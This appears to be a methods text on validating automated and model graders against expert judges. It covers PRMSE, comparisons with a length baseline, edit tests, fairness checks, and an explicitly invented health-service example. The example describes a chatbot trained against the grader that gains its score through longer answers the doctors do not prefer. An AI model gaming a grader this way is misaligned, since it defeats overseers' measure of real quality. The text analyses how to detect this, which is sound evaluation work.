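A grader could pass as a substitute for one expert and still miss much of what experts have in common. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a statistic that measures this more directly, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It compares the program's marks with "true" scores, meaning the average marks that an unlimited number of similar readers would give. Nobody can observe these scores, but two independent marks per essay are enough to estimate how far the program is from them overall:

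reader error = average of (first mark − second mark)² ÷ 2

true variance = variance of the two-reader averages − reader error ÷ 2

program error = average of (two-reader average − program's mark)² − reader error ÷ 2

PRMSE = 1 − program error ÷ true variance

A value of 1 means the program reproduces the true scores exactly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average mark. Here are invented figures for one program on the same essays, marked first by careful readers and then by careless ones.

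| | Careful readers | Careless readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference between readers | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Reader error | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Variance of two-reader averages | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| True variance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average squared difference, program and two-reader average | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Program error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance explained, without correction | .58 | .47 |
| PRMSE | .75 | .75 |

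Without a correction for the readers' errors, the same marks from a program look worse when the readers are careless. In a simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the uncorrected figure for one program ranged from .43 to .71 depending on how well the readers agreed, while PRMSE, which includes the correction, stayed between .76 and .82. The true value was .80. A common check, which subtracts the program's agreement with readers from the readers' agreement with each other, ranked some nearly perfect programs below mediocre ones.

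PRMSE is also lower when marks are too high on average or too spread out. Some of the simulated programs correlated at .71 with the true scores but predicted them almost no better than a constant mark would, because random error had inflated the spread of their marks. Rescaling the marks would have raised PRMSE to about .50. A developer who only needs a ranking should therefore look at the correlation as well.

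Loukina and colleagues recommend estimating PRMSE from at least 1,000 essays with two marks each, or perhaps 500 if the readers' marks correlate above .65. With 100 essays and poor agreement, some estimates came out around 1.6, though the true value cannot exceed 1. The essays with two marks should be a random sample, because adding very good and very bad essays would increase the true variance and raise PRMSE even if the program's errors stayed the same. Doubling the true variance in the table would raise PRMSE from .75 to .875.

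If the experts only compared pairs, researchers could build a separate scale from each random half of the panel and use the two values for each piece as its two marks. They would first need to convert the grader's marks to that scale, using other pieces. Casabianca and colleagues note that PRMSE has no established pass mark, and no value proves validity. The method assumes that readers' errors are random and independent, so a bias shared by all readers becomes part of the "true" score.

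### Simpler explanations for agreement

A grader may agree with experts because it responds to the quality of the work or to something that usually accompanies quality. To find out which, researchers can compare it with simpler methods on the same pairs of answers. One method picks the longer answer, and another uses surface features such as sentence length, rare words and headings. A third adds up the rubric points, and a fourth adds them up with weights fitted to experts' choices on other pairs.

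Only the pairs on which the grader and the simpler method disagree can show which of them better matches the experts. Suppose the grader and the length rule make the same choice in 150 of 200 pairs. If most of the experts agree with the grader in 35 of the other 50, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If they agree with it in only 25, the grader has done no better than the length rule.

The simpler methods can also work together. Researchers can fit this model to some of the pairs and test it on the rest:

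log-odds that an expert prefers A = b(1) × difference in length + b(2) × difference in surface features + b(3) × difference in rubric points + b(4) × grader's verdict

If dropping the grader's verdict doesn't make the predictions worse, the grader adds nothing to the other information. If length alone predicts as well as the grader does, the grader's agreement with human judges is not evidence that it can judge quality. The grader may still do more than count words, because the better answers may happen to be longer. To find out, researchers would need to test it on pairs of equal length, or pairs in which the better answer is shorter, as in JudgmentBench's follow-up.

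If the plain rubric sum did as well as the grader, the grader's overall verdict captured nothing the experts value beyond the criteria, and the sum is easier to inspect. If only the sum with fitted weights did as well, the criteria were probably adequate but the original weights were not. When the grader being tested is a rubric sum, the comparison should include a model's overall choice made without the rubric.

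### Edits, pass marks and groups

Editing an answer and grading it again shows more directly what affects a grader's scores. Experts should also compare some edited answers with the originals to confirm that those edits had the intended effect.

| Edit | What a sound grader should do |
|---|---|
| Multiply a dose by ten | Strongly prefer the original |
| Delete the most important advice | Prefer the original |
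| Reverse the conclusion but keep the reasoning | Prefer the original |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | Show no consistent preference |
| Add true but irrelevant facts | Not prefer the longer version |
| Add a sentence praising the answer | Not prefer the edited version |
| Swap the order of the two answers | Make the same choice |

The size of the effect also matters. Researchers can check whether extra detail compensates for the danger by adding a few details to the dangerous answer and asking both the experts and the grader to choose again.

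Graders that give marks need checks at both ends of the scale and around any pass mark. Blank pages and copies of the question should get the lowest mark. Near the pass mark, small errors can change whether a candidate passes. If the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 marks, a candidate whom the panel would put 2 marks above the pass mark has a 31% chance of failing, while a candidate 8 marks above it has about a 2% chance.

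Researchers should also compare the grader's marks across groups of writers, such as native speakers and learners of the language. Work that the panel rates equally should get the same marks from the grader on average, whichever group wrote it. The panel's mark for each piece should be an average over several experts, because random errors in the panel's marks can make a fair grader appear to favour one group when the groups' work differs in average quality.

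### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The health service asks four doctors to compare 200 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers. The grader is given a rubric and compares the same pairs. The doctors are unanimous on 110 pairs, split three to one on 64 and evenly divided on 26. The ceiling is therefore (110 + 0.75 × 64 + 0.5 × 26) ÷ 200, or 85.5%.

The service then trains a chatbot to get higher scores from the grader. For 200 new questions, the doctors and the grader compare the trained chatbot's answers with those of the untrained one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example gives all four doctors the same totals.

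| | Ordinary pairs | Optimised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and doctor make the same choice | 155 | 87 |
| They differ, and most of the other doctors side with the grader | 25 | 23 |
| They differ, and most of the other doctors side with the doctor | 20 | 90 |
| Grader's advantage, a(G) | .900 | .550 |
| Doctor's advantage, a(E) | .875 | .885 |
| Doctor's lead | −.025 | .335 |

On ordinary pairs, the grader does slightly better than the doctor. It passes easily with ε at 0.2 (t = −6.7) and would also pass with ε at 0.1. On the optimised pairs, the doctor leads by more than 0.2, so the grader fails.

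Here is how often each method agrees with a single doctor.

| Method | Ordinary pairs | Optimised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 66% | 38% |
| Surface features | 69% | 39% |
| Plain rubric sum | 72% | 40% |
| Fitted rubric sum | 74% | 45% |
| Model grader | 78% | 44% |
| Another doctor | 75% | 72% |
| Agreement ceiling | 86% | 84% |

The grader beat every simpler method on ordinary pairs, although its lead over the fitted sum was small and needs checking on more pairs. On the optimised pairs, it did worse than guessing. The trained chatbot's answer was always the longer one, and the grader chose it in 90% of pairs, while the doctors chose it in 38%. The doctors agreed with each other nearly as well as they had on the ordinary pairs, so the optimised pairs were not simply harder to judge.

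Mixing the two kinds of pair could have hidden the failure. If the service had added only 50 optimised pairs to the 200 ordinary ones, with the same rates of agreement, the doctor's lead over the whole set would have been .047, and the grader would have passed with a t of −4.5.

These results would support using the grader to compare chatbots that nobody has trained or selected to score well on it, but not using its score as a reward or to decide when to stop training. In ordinary answers, length and detail correlated with what the doctors valued. Training broke that correlation, so the grader's earlier agreement with the doctors is little evidence of how well it grades the new answers.

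The service would therefore have to repeat the test, with new questions and new expert judgements, after anyone tried to raise the grader's scores. Training a model to score well is the obvious example, but picking the highest-scoring of many drafts, rewriting a chatbot's prompt until its score rises, or coaching students to write for an essay grader can have the same effect. The service would also have to repeat the test after changing the grader's own model or prompt.

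### Feedback and appeals

A school can use the holistic judgement to decide the grade and component scores to show the student what to work on. A holistic verdict alone gives a student little to act on and a failed candidate nothing specific to dispute.

Component scores that are listed separately need no weights, which are hard to get right. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* examined 48 expert-written rubrics and found that 10 gave more weight to the criteria that a panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of personas played by GPT-5.5, so human experts might disagree.

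The feedback still has to be correct. One check is whether experts identify the same weaknesses as the grader. A better check is to give component scores to a random half of the writers, give the others only an overall mark, and let everyone revise. Experts who don't know which writers got component scores then compare each revision with its original. If the writers who got them improve more, the component scores are useful as feedback even if they don't add up to the holistic judgement.

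Appeals are harder to handle because a school shouldn't present component scores as the reasons for a grade if they played no part in it. It could instead have new readers judge the work again and explain their decision. Where the law requires specific reasons, as it may for a professional licence, published criteria with a few essential requirements may be better, even if they match experts' overall judgement less closely.

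### Cost, bias and outside standards

The test mainly takes up experts' time. At three minutes a comparison, the four doctors in the example would need 80 hours in total for their 1,600 choices. Comparing some professional documents takes an hour each time, so the same design would take 1,600 hours. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items with three human verdicts each were often enough for their test, which would mean 300 comparisons, although tasks with only two possible answers need more items. Experts have to judge only the sample, and the grader can mark everything else.

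A panel's bias is harder to deal with, because a grader with the same bias will look better. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of judges with different views, a model that matched the larger group usually passed. They suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three verdicts from each group on every item. This can show that a grader agrees more with one group, but it can't reveal a bias that all the experts share.

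To check whether the test identifies accurate models, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. One of Omar and colleagues' collections, a set of small photographs, had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that agreement with people can identify accurate models when there is a right answer, but naming the object in a photograph is very different from judging an essay.

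For complex work, researchers can create answers of known quality by planting errors or by asking for work at different levels, as JudgmentBench did. Planted errors are the more reliable standard, because a prompt that asks for excellent work may only produce longer work. Researchers can also check grades against later outcomes. The health service could give people a description of a case and one of two answers, chosen at random, then see which answer leads to safer decisions. If people often make a dangerous choice after reading the answer that both the doctors and the grader preferred, the service should question the doctors' judgement as well as the grader's. This experiment measures only part of quality, since an answer can lead to the right decision and still be needlessly frightening.
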